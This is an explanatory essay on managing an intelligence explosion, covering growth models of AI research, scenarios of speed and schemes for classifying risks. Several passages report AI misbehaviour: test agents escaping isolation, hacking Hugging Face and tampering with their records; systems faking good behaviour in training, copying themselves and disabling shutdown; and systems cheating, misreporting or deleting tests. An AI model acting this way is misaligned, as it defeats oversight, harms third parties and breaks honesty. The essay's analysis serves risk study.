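# Planning for an intelligence explosion: how to map its risks and opportunities, rank them, and manage the transition

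## What it means to manage an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less. In such a period, AI systems do part of the work of building better ones, the better ones do a larger part, and each round can take less time than the last. If research sped up tenfold, a year of progress at the 2026 pace would take about five weeks.

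Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches skilled people across almost all cognitive work. For example, a single AGI system could draft a contract, debug a program and plan a clinical trial as well as the people who do those jobs. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every cognitive field. A chess program doesn't qualify because it beats humans at only one game, whereas a superintelligent system would outdo the leading researchers in fields as different as mathematics, biology and military strategy. An intelligence explosion is one possibly quick route from AGI to superintelligence.

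Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. For example, if a user tells a coding assistant to make a program pass its tests, an aligned assistant fixes the program, while a misaligned one might delete the tests.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* uses extinction as its central example, but also covers the disempowerment of humanity and a dystopian world. A global dictatorship that used AI police to stay in power permanently would therefore count, even if nobody died when it was founded. An existential opportunity is a chance to permanently and greatly improve the long-term future. The institute's example is a utopian world. A more modest one would be a lasting settlement, negotiated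 with the help of AI, that ended war between the great powers.

### From whether it will happen to how to handle it

Alan Turing expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control, as Muehlhauser (2012) records in *AI Risk & Opportunity: A Timeline of Early Ideas and Arguments*. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism of an intelligence explosion in 1959 and named it in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

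*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition relies on the machine to solve the control problem it creates, an approach that planners still argue over. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

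The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge was much less cheerful. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used "singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence starts to drive progress and existing models of the future stop working. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also thought that nobody could prevent it, because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, and a country that outlawed the work would only ensure that someone else got there first.

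He was no more hopeful about containment. If jailers who thought a million times more slowly than you locked you in your house, then over some years of your time you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He also expected building strict rules into the machine to fail, because rules tight enough to be safe would make it weaker than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

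Vinge argued that because humans start the process, they still have some freedom to set its initial conditions, much as a small push can start an avalanche. He admitted that the right push may be hard to identify. This is an early version of the idea behind managing an intelligence explosion, that people may be able to influence its course even if they cannot stop it. Vinge's case that it cannot be stopped is weaker than it sounds, because he reasoned from incentives alone and did not examine the technologies that governments have held back.

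For a long time, few scientists took these ideas seriously. The astronomer Martin Rees put Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond the edge of "the visionary fringe", according to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on existential safety in AI. The history treats his scepticism as reasonable, because the early writers had no formal framework or observations to support such large claims. It dates the start of formal work to the 2000s.

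As that work grew, the philosopher David Chalmers split the question in two. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, Chalmers (2010) first asks whether there is good reason to expect an intelligence explosion, then how people could "negotiate" one to raise the chances of a good outcome. The Singularity Institute, a research nonprofit, separated timing from management more sharply. It said it did not know when the explosion would come and set out to learn how to make the consequences good, reasoning that intervening makes sense only if the outcome is not yet settled.

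Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, supplied the distinction that later planning builds on. They review the evidence for three claims:

- There is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100.
- If they do, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion.
- An uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefit, if people can achieve it.

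The chapter ends with recommendations for raising the odds of a controlled explosion relative to an uncontrolled one. Its third claim matters most for a planner because it makes the value of the explosion depend on how it unfolds. Someone who accepts all three claims cannot simply be for or against the event. The phrase "if we can achieve it" is also important, because contrasting the two outcomes does not establish that anyone knows how to bring about the better one.

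In the same year Luke Muehlhauser began a series of posts in which he took the stakes for granted and asked what to do about them. *AI Risk and Opportunity: A Strategic Analysis* (2012) consists largely of questions, such as how fast the takeoff will be, which interventions deserve priority, which problems people must solve themselves and which they can have an AI solve, and how hard it would be to stabilise the world so that safety work could proceed slowly. Muehlhauser also points out the basic difficulty of planning for an intelligence explosion, which is that nobody can run several and keep the one that turned out best. Planners have to reason in advance from models, partial analogies and whatever early evidence the technology provides.

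Someone can firmly control an intelligence explosion and it can still go very badly for everyone else. The contrast between controlled and uncontrolled explosions misses this possibility, which took longer to get attention. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue against what they call the "all or nothing" view, on which humanity either fails at alignment and loses everything or succeeds and lets aligned AI solve the remaining problems. Besides takeover by AI, they consider takeover by the humans who control it, new weapons, and unsettled questions such as the rights of digital beings. They grant that aligned superintelligence could help with some of these problems. But some will arrive before it does, and some remedies, such as an agreement to share power, are feasible only while no party has pulled ahead.

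### Where the automation of AI research stands

By late 2026 the leading AI companies had handed much of their own research work to AI systems. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) collect the newest figures in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose contributors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of its research and development that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic produced these figures about itself, and they don't measure how much faster its research has become, since a laboratory can delegate most of its coding and still have to wait for experiments to finish. The best systems now complete research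 tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023. They also sometimes disobey instructions, cheat or misreport what they have done, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would set off an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite tentative extrapolations that AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

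Even a planner who doubts those extrapolations has a reason to start early. Progress during an intelligence explosion would move faster than ordinary policymaking, as Chan and colleagues point out, so governments would have to prepare their measures beforehand and activate them as evidence came in. Preparing would waste some effort if no explosion came, but the consequences of being unprepared for one could be irreversible.

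### A working definition of management

"Singularity management" has no settled technical meaning, partly because "singularity" is used in several ways. Chalmers's later response to critics, *The Singularity: A Reply*, treats a singularity and an intelligence explosion as the same thing, whereas Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, from David Wood's book *The Singularity Principles*, distinguishes four common usages, ranging from the disruption of a single industry to an event after which nobody can foresee what happens. "Intelligence explosion" is the narrower and more useful term. Managing one means choosing the transition's speed, order, safeguards and distribution of power, rather than predicting or setting its date.

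Speed matters because people do not speed up along with their technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that even a twenty-four-hour deadline would have pushed the American government into a much riskier course. Because human thought and institutional timetables would not speed up with everything else, the decade would be closer to a century of normal length in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow that AI advisers might win back some of the lost time, but people and institutions would still limit how fast anyone could reach a good decision.

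Order means the sequence in which capabilities and defences arrive. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture, ship and inject a vaccine. An AI system skilled in biology is therefore more dangerous if it arrives before good protections against misuse than if it arrives after them. In computer security, attack and defence are both largely digital, so they might keep pace with each other.

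Safeguards include alignment work, human oversight of AI research and the containment of systems under test. A recent failure shows why the definition includes all three. OpenAI set roughly 1,200 internal agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) to work on hacking exercises, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The agents did not need to be superintelligent to do this. Oversight may also get harder as AI research is automated, because people who no longer do the research gradually lose the expertise needed to spot faults in it.

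The older contrast between controlled and uncontrolled explosions left out the distribution of power. Elections, courts and rival states limit power only while no single actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the rest, and an explosion inside one company or country could give one actor that ability. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose, among other things, spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries before the explosion begins.

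None of these four choices sets a date for the transition. Managing the transition differs from predicting its date, as a forecaster does by expecting AGI in 2029, and from changing its date, as a government does by delaying it to 2035. A developer manages the transition by requiring three months of outside testing before each new model may do AI research. This testing also delays superintelligence, so managing and delaying overlap, but the distinction is still useful. Two explosions that begin in the same month can differ enormously in how long they last and in who holds power at the end, and a delay may achieve little if nobody uses it for safety work or institution-building.

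### The steps of the work

A complete plan includes decisions about both timing and management. Each step below depends on the ones before it, although a surprise at any point can force the planner to start over.

1. Estimate the speed. The time that people will have for every other decision depends on how quickly AI improves once it does its own research, and that depends in turn on whether growing research effort outweighs the growing difficulty of new discoveries.
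2. List what could go permanently wrong and what could go permanently right. A list that holds only dangers will make every delay look free.
3. Rank the entries, because money and political attention will not stretch to all of them.
4. Decide what to prepare now and what to leave to later, more capable AI. Some technical problems may keep; a bargain over the sharing of power probably will not.
5. Choose when to deploy superintelligence. Waiting gives safety researchers time to lower the chance of catastrophe, but people go on dying of diseases that it might have cured, and other threats to civilisation persist in the meantime.
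6. Choose an overall plan: stop, slow down, proceed with safeguards, or race to stay ahead of a rival.
7. Set triggers. These are observable signs, each with a response that the parties have agreed on in advance. A government might decide, for example, that outside auditors will enter a company once AI systems carry out a stated share of its research without close supervision.

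## Estimating how fast the change could come

Economists and AI researchers have modelled how much faster AI software would improve once AI systems do the research behind it, and how much faster technology as a whole would advance once AI supplies most of the world's research effort. Planners need estimates of both because one acceleration can happen without the other. Even if AI software reached diminishing returns early, medicine, weapons and manufacturing could still change faster than any government has had to cope with before.

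### The software feedback loop

AI can speed up its own development through better hardware or better software. Software here means the algorithms, training data and code behind AI systems, together with the way a company organises its research. The software loop is the quicker of the two. A company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, whereas a better chip has to wait for years of manufacturing and construction. The loop has four steps:

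1. A company gives research tasks to its best AI systems.
2. The systems find an improvement, such as a training method that needs half the computation to reach the same ability.
3. On the same chips, the company can now run more AI researchers, or train more capable ones.
4. The larger or better workforce finds the next improvement sooner, and the cycle repeats.

The leading AI companies employ only thousands of human researchers, but AI systems could do the work of millions. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues say this could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.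 The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's systems, which may be wrong.

Most technologies help a little with their own improvement, but not enough to cause explosive progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the Xerox 914, a photocopier released in 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library, including those at Xerox developing the next photocopier, but the effect was tiny and soon died out. AI may differ because it can take over a growing share of AI research, so each advance speeds up more of the work.

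### Diminishing returns and the dividing line

Chan and colleagues identify four frictions that could slow the loop: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that inherently take time. Researchers have studied diminishing returns most closely, and a short derivation shows when they are strong enough to keep the loop from accelerating.

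Let A stand for the quality of AI software and E for the amount of research labour. A standard equation from the economics of innovation gives the rate at which software improves:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles their output at any given moment. If it is lower, output less than doubles because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly progress slows as researchers use up the easy discoveries.

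Once AI does all the research, labour grows in step with software, because software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. So E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ

Dividing by A gives the proportional growth rate of software, g:

g = c × A^(λ−β)

Differentiating g with respect to time then shows whether growth speeds up or slows down:

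dg/dt = (λ − β) × g²

Chan and colleagues define the returns to research effort, r, as λ/β. Substituting r gives:

dg/dt = β(r − 1) × g²

Both β and g² are positive, so whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether r is above or below 1. r is roughly the number of times that software quality doubles when research labour doubles. If r is 1, each doubling of software quality produces just enough extra labour to deliver the next doubling in the same time. Each doubling takes longer than the last if r is below 1, and less time if r is above 1.

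Small differences in r greatly change how fast software improves. Suppose the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months. Nine doublings would make software roughly 500 times better. With λ = 0.8 and β = 1, r is 0.8, and those nine doublings take more than six years. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, r is about 1.39, and they take about 17 months.

### What the estimates of r imply

In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data to estimate r for three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β = 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes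 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software progress alone takes to double training efficiency, the tenfold increase takes about 1.5 years.

The 1.5 years begin when AI has fully automated AI research, which had not happened by October 2026. The calculation also assumes that r stays constant and that nothing else slows progress.

The starting pace matters as much as r does. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) mentions a slower measure of progress. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700, which means training efficiency doubled about every nine months. Starting from that pace, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly three years instead of 1.5. This measure leaves out many improvements in what models can do, so it probably understates progress.

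The average λ of 1.40 is also odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, although researchers usually duplicate some of each other's work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) presents the same growth model with λ at 1 or below. If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.39, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

Uncertainty about r itself is more serious. Two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, with lower ends of 0.73 and 0.38. In those two subfields, the data cannot rule out that the loop would fade. Chan and colleagues also list reasons why all three estimates could be off:

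- Computing power grew rapidly during the period that the data cover. Some software advances pay off only at large scale, so the estimates may credit software with gains that depended on more chips. This would make r too high.
- Most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better use of tools. This would make r too low.
- Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers in a field, which could push r in either direction.
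- The estimates use training efficiency, but the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on how cheaply the systems run.

The model also has to break down at some point, because its doublings keep getting shorter and software quality would become infinite after about 19 months, only two months after the tenfold speed-up. Economists have tested such equations against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates considered here. The estimates of r make a software-driven explosion a serious possibility, but they are too weak to support a timetable.

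### Compute, data and research judgement

Researchers need computing power (compute) to run experiments, which limits how fast they can test new ideas. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this limit in 2025. According to Chan and colleagues, the sparse data available suggest that better software alone could not drive an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not solve this by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for research and training in the same proportion.

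However, experiments may not have to grow so much, because researchers can already predict some results at large scale from very small tests, and AI systems may get better at this. But researchers may learn little from small tests about what works in the largest models. Only the AI companies have the data to settle this question, and until they share it, the need for more compute remains the best reason to doubt that an explosion could happen within months.

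Data constraints vary more between fields. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers get around this by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that work. This method suits AI research fairly well, because an AI system can change code and quickly measure the effect. It works less well in biology, where feedback often comes from slow, costly experiments. An intelligence explosion could therefore produce systems that are excellent at AI research but much weaker in other fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" from "broad" capabilities for this reason.

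Some research tasks may be hard to automate, and even if a company automated 90% of its research, the remaining 10% could set the pace. Nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate, but the most likely candidate is judging which ideas deserve an expensive experiment. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which AI systems were better than human experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas would work. They also cite a model in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough produces an intelligence explosion despite such bottlenecks.

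### How short each cycle can get

Training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers can work around this delay by repeatedly improving a finished model or by finding ways to train new ones faster, but nobody knows how much either method can help.

Ord examines how such delays affect an explosion. The equations above treat improvement as continuous, but in practice it comes in steps, one per trip around the loop. He calls the length of a trip the generation time. Suppose each generation of computers does the research for the next and doubles its speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. But if every trip takes at least a month, at most 48 can fit into four years, and growth stays finite however large each step is.

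Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can fall close to zero. Designing the next chip-making technology takes decades, and designing better training methods takes months. An AI system can rewrite its own supporting software in seconds, but the gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. He expects growth to accelerate while AI shortens generation times, continue at a steady but much higher rate once they cannot get any shorter, and finally level off.

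This argument rules out infinite improvement, which hardly anyone expected, but it still allows an explosion fast enough to matter to planners. If each new model took three months and made AI software three times better, software would improve 81-fold in a year.

Efficiency may also have plenty of room to improve before growth levels off. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate very roughly that language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain does. Closing that gap would take about 17 doublings of efficiency, twice as many as the tenfold speed-up needs. But Ord warns that an explosion could stall far below any such limit, for example if the training data lacked important kinds of knowledge.

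### Signs of acceleration so far

AI companies already delegate much of their research to AI, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that greater AI participation alone does not show that AI progress can sustain itself. For that, the improvements from one cycle must add to the capacity for further improvement. In late 2025, El Louadi could still argue in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that no AI system had ever sustained its own improvement.

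Cunningham and colleagues offer the most direct test of whether AI could keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They calculate that for the acceleration to continue, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared.

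On these numbers, AI is speeding up research but could not keep the acceleration going by itself. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough, and it relies on reported productivity gains. They also find that the gain per point has been rising lately, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their result is compatible with an r above 1 because r applies after full automation, whereas the 9% applies to a period when people still did much of the work.

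A second sign comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a human expert would need to do the tasks AI systems can complete. This length used to double about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse used the slower rate to project that AI would automate many month-long tasks within three to six years. The faster rate gives the mid-2028 date that Chan and colleagues cite for AI completing months-long research projects.

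Both projections go far beyond what METR can measure, since its longest test tasks take a person 16 hours. Ord adds that the measure could rise sharply simply because a system had become almost perfectly reliable at routine computer work. Such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

Forecasters now expect earlier dates too. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will exist, meaning an AI that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland made a similar change. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project again reported slightly shorter timelines, with somewhat more confidence in them. An Automated Coder would not necessarily have good research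 judgement, so a planner should not treat its arrival as the date of full automation.

### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

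Many of them still doubted that progress would explode. Sixteen were sceptical on technical grounds, although only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Eleven mentioned compute as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate.

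Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Both groups have reasons to favor the views they hold. People who believe in rapid progress tend to join the companies, which also need to impress investors. Academics told the interviewers that discussing an intelligence explosion could damage their reputations.

We cannot estimate from this study what share of all AI researchers hold these views. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, ten of whom they found through referrals and professional contacts. One person developed the categories for sorting the answers, and nobody checked whether someone else would have sorted them the same way. The interviews also took place before the big rise in automation in 2026. They are mainly useful as evidence that people close to the work can take the risk very seriously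 while doubting the most explosive forecasts.

### A century of technology in a decade

Faster AI research does not automatically bring faster progress in medicine, energy or weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse model that step separately, with what economists call an idea production function:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology in the whole economy, S is total research effort and α is a constant. The exponents have the same roles as before but different values. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75, so that 100 times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times as fast. They set β at 2.4, based on work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues covering 1930 to 2015. The ratio λ/β is about 0.3, far below the estimates for AI software. Rapid progress in general technology would therefore have to come from a very large increase in research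 effort.

With these values, research effort that grows by 4% a year raises productivity by 1.25% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse use that as the normal pace of technological progress. They then work out how much effort would deliver a century of such progress in ten years:

1. Research effort must first jump about 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is about 10. This makes progress ten times faster at once.
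2. To keep up that pace as discoveries get harder, effort must then grow by 40% a year instead of 4%. Over ten years this multiplies it by about 29.
3. Together, the two steps require about 620 times the original effort. If effort grows smoothly, without the initial jump, it has to roughly double every year.

Their conservative case easily exceeds this requirement. It covers the decade after AI research effort matches total human research effort, and assumes that training runs have stopped growing, there is no software feedback loop, and other improvements have slowed by about 30%. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. In the model, this yields more than 300 years' worth of technological progress.

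Research also needs laboratories, materials and clinical trials, which do not multiply along with AI researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse adjust for this by giving physical labour and equipment a 30% weight in research and assuming that they do not grow at all. The required research effort then rises roughly tenfold, to 10,000 times the original level, which is still a thousandth of what the conservative case supplies. They add that AI could design better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Progress could also average ten times the normal rate even if drug trials remained slow.

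The weak point is the shape of the function. At λ = 0.75, ten million times the effort would make research almost 180,000 times faster before discoveries got any harder. No one has observed anything remotely like that. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an alternative in a note, based on a suggestion from the economist Phil Trammell. AI researchers would do the easily shared work first, and eventually extra researchers would have almost nothing useful to do except wait for experiments. In this version, the growth rate depends on the logarithm of research effort:

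growth rate of technology = θ × ln(S), where θ is a constant

The same ten million-fold increase now raises annual growth from 1.5% to 19.6%, only about 13 times faster. That barely meets the tenfold target, even though this version leaves out the growing difficulty of discovery. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case for a century in a decade "no longer seems clear" on these assumptions. Their main conclusion, that such a decade is more likely than not, therefore depends on how well enormous numbers of AI researchers could work in parallel, which nobody has been able to test.

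Robots could eventually loosen the physical limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a rapid and sustained acceleration of industrial growth an "industrial explosion". It would begin when AI and robots could do nearly all the work of building more factories, power plants, chips and robots. In one of their examples, a robot costs $100,000 and replaces a worker who earns $50,000 a year. The robot works about five times as many hours, so it produces $250,000 of work a year. It costs perhaps $25,000 a year to run, so it pays for itself in less than six months. In another example, automated factories build copies of themselves and double in number about every two and a half years.

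The robot calculation describes only the early stage, since each robot's work would become less valuable as robots became common. People would also have to build the first generations of robots. But an industrial explosion would supply more chips and power for AI, which could restart a software loop that had stalled for lack of compute.

### Three speeds to plan for

In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse thought there was a roughly even chance that a software feedback loop would make AI progress accelerate. Later evidence does not support a much more precise estimate. It best fits an acceleration lasting several years, because the central estimates of r are above 1 but compute and training time are likely to slow the process. The case for this middle speed is not strong enough to justify ignoring a faster or slower one.

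If there is no explosion, because r is below 1 or compute holds AI research back, progress continues to depend on more chips, data and people. Governments then have time to pass laws in the ordinary way, see how they work over several generations of AI, and correct them. They also have time to build new institutions and train staff. Other technology could still advance quickly, since the conservative case for a century of progress in a decade involves no software feedback loop.

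A years-long explosion might spread the tenfold speed-up over three to five years. That would leave time to test each generation of AI before the next one begins its research, to pass one or two rounds of emergency legislation, and to conclude international agreements that diplomats have already drafted. It would probably not leave enough time to create a regulator from nothing and let it learn from its mistakes, so planners would need to have the inspectors, legal powers and technical standards in place near the start.

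An explosion that takes months would leave time only for measures that governments and companies had already agreed on, funded and rehearsed. The early stage could also seem misleadingly slow. With the central estimates of r, the pace of progress doubles in nine or ten months, then reaches ten times its original rate in less than eight more. A government that waited for unmistakable evidence would have very little time left to act on it. Even a short delay would eventually put a company far behind its rivals. Once progress was ten times as fast as in 2026, a three-month safety test would give them time to make as much progress as two and a half years would bring at the 2026 rate.

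## Listing the risks and opportunities

Planners also need to know what people will have to decide during an intelligence explosion, however fast it is. They therefore list the developments that could make the long-term future permanently worse or better. The list becomes a map when it also records how these developments are connected. For example, a new weapon could make blackmail easier, which could help a reckless group gain power.

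Anyone listing the risks and opportunities has to decide how serious a development must be to include, how to sort the entries, and how to check for gaps. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) checks for gaps with a fault tree, a method from safety engineering. A fault tree starts from the accident engineers want to avoid and divides the possible causes with a series of questions. If the answers to each question cover every case, every way the accident could happen has a place on the tree.

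A scheme for classifying risks can cover every case and still be useless. Critch and Russell give the example of sorting disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month. Every disaster would fit into one of two groups, but the grouping wouldn't help anyone prevent one. It is more important for a scheme to help people notice new risks or find remedies than to be complete. Researchers have mostly sorted risks by outcome, cause, or the decisions people will face.

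### Sorting by outcome

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted the ways humanity could lose its future into four classes:

- Bangs are sudden disasters that wipe out intelligent life, such as the release of an engineered virus.
- In a crunch, people survive but can never develop into a far more capable "posthuman" civilisation. A world government might use advanced surveillance to suppress every attempt at change, for instance.
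- In a shriek, a posthuman civilisation does arise, but it achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. This could happen if a small group controlled the first superintelligence and imposed its own values on everyone.
- A whimper is a gradual and irreversible loss of the things people value. In a race to colonise space, for example, the winners might be those who spent everything they had on further expansion.

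*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) reorganised the classes of existential risk around technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has nearly as much productive power and control over nature as it could ever get. Humanity could go extinct before reaching maturity, stagnate permanently below it, reach it in a badly flawed way, or reach it in good condition and be ruined later. In one flawed outcome, machines without conscious experience replace people, and the world could be very rich with nobody there to enjoy it.

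Sorting by outcome keeps a planner from thinking only about extinction, as Bostrom said most earlier discussion had. It is less helpful for deciding what to do. An engineered virus and a badly programmed superintelligence could both cause a bang, but vaccine makers can do something about the first and only AI developers about the second. Some classes also depend on a value judgement, because calling a future badly flawed requires some view of what a good one would be.

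Another criticism, from *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, is that Bostrom sets the threshold unnecessarily high and so puts planetary-scale violence in a lesser category. Bostrom did say that "endurable" disasters can be horrible, and gave a decade-long Nazi-style empire as an example. But a war that humanity could recover from might still determine who controls superintelligence, so it belongs on the list as a possible cause of permanent loss.

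### Sorting by cause and responsibility

Critch and Russell sort harms by who is accountable for the AI technology and what they intended. Their questions lead to six types:

1. No single group is accountable. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and briefly wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market.
2. The creators did not expect the technology to have a large effect, as when a research prototype leaks from a laboratory.
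3. They expected a large effect but not a harmful one.
4. They expected harm and accepted it as a side effect of seeking profit or influence.
5. Criminals or terrorists built the AI to cause harm.
6. A state built it to cause harm, for example in a war.

This is useful because the right remedy depends on who causes the harm. The threat of lawsuits may restrain a company that knowingly sells a harmful product, but it won't stop a terrorist, and it is hard to apply to a crash caused by fifty firms at once.

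*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) groups risks by four causes: malicious use, competitive races, accidents within organisations, and "rogue" AI systems that escape human control. These causes often combine. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they acted without permission, but OpenAI had also failed to isolate them. A planner who filed the incident only under rogue AI might overlook OpenAI's failure.

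The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of risks gathered from many published lists. It records whether a person or an AI system caused each risk, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. A database like this is useful for checking whether a list of risks has left anything out. But sorting by cause works best when there is a recognisable harm to explain. It is little help with questions such as who should own the resources of the solar system, where nobody has done anything wrong yet but an early decision could matter for a very long time.

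### Sorting by the decisions people will face

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse define a grand challenge as a development whose handling significantly affects the value of present and future life, so a single entry can include both dangers and opportunities. Atomically precise manufacturing, for example, would assemble objects molecule by molecule. It could produce medicines and machines that repair cells, but also artificial bacteria that the human immune system has little defence against.

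This scheme produces a less orderly list. The entries include technologies, social processes and unsettled moral questions. They overlap, and no fault tree guarantees that the list is complete. It is still the best of these schemes for planning, because each entry points to a decision somebody will have to make. The list can include outcome and cause as extra columns.

### Takeover, weapons and concentrated power

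AI takeover could begin with a system whose goals differ from those of its developers. People currently look for bad behaviour during training and penalise it, but this stops working once a system does things that its evaluators can't understand. A capable system might also behave well during training because it expected to gain power later. Before anyone discovered this, the system could copy itself and disable its shutdown mechanisms. Some people may also deliberately give AI systems harmful goals, as the makers of "ChaosGPT" did soon after the release of GPT-4.

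New destructive technologies would threaten people even if AI stayed under control. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-discovery system to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse add engineered pathogens, much larger nuclear arsenals and swarms of tiny drones. They calculate that a large aircraft hangar could hold one deadly, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth.

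Technology could also make countries more willing to use the weapons they have. If one nuclear power built an effective missile defence, it could attack without fear of retaliation. A rival that expected this might strike first. Even peaceful industry could become destructive at a large enough scale. If fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight that reaches Earth, their waste heat would warm the planet by tens of degrees.

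Power could become concentrated because rulers would no longer need many people's help. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. An automated army and civil service would remove this check. Someone could also seize such an army through a hidden instruction in its software, or a leading company could build one of its own.

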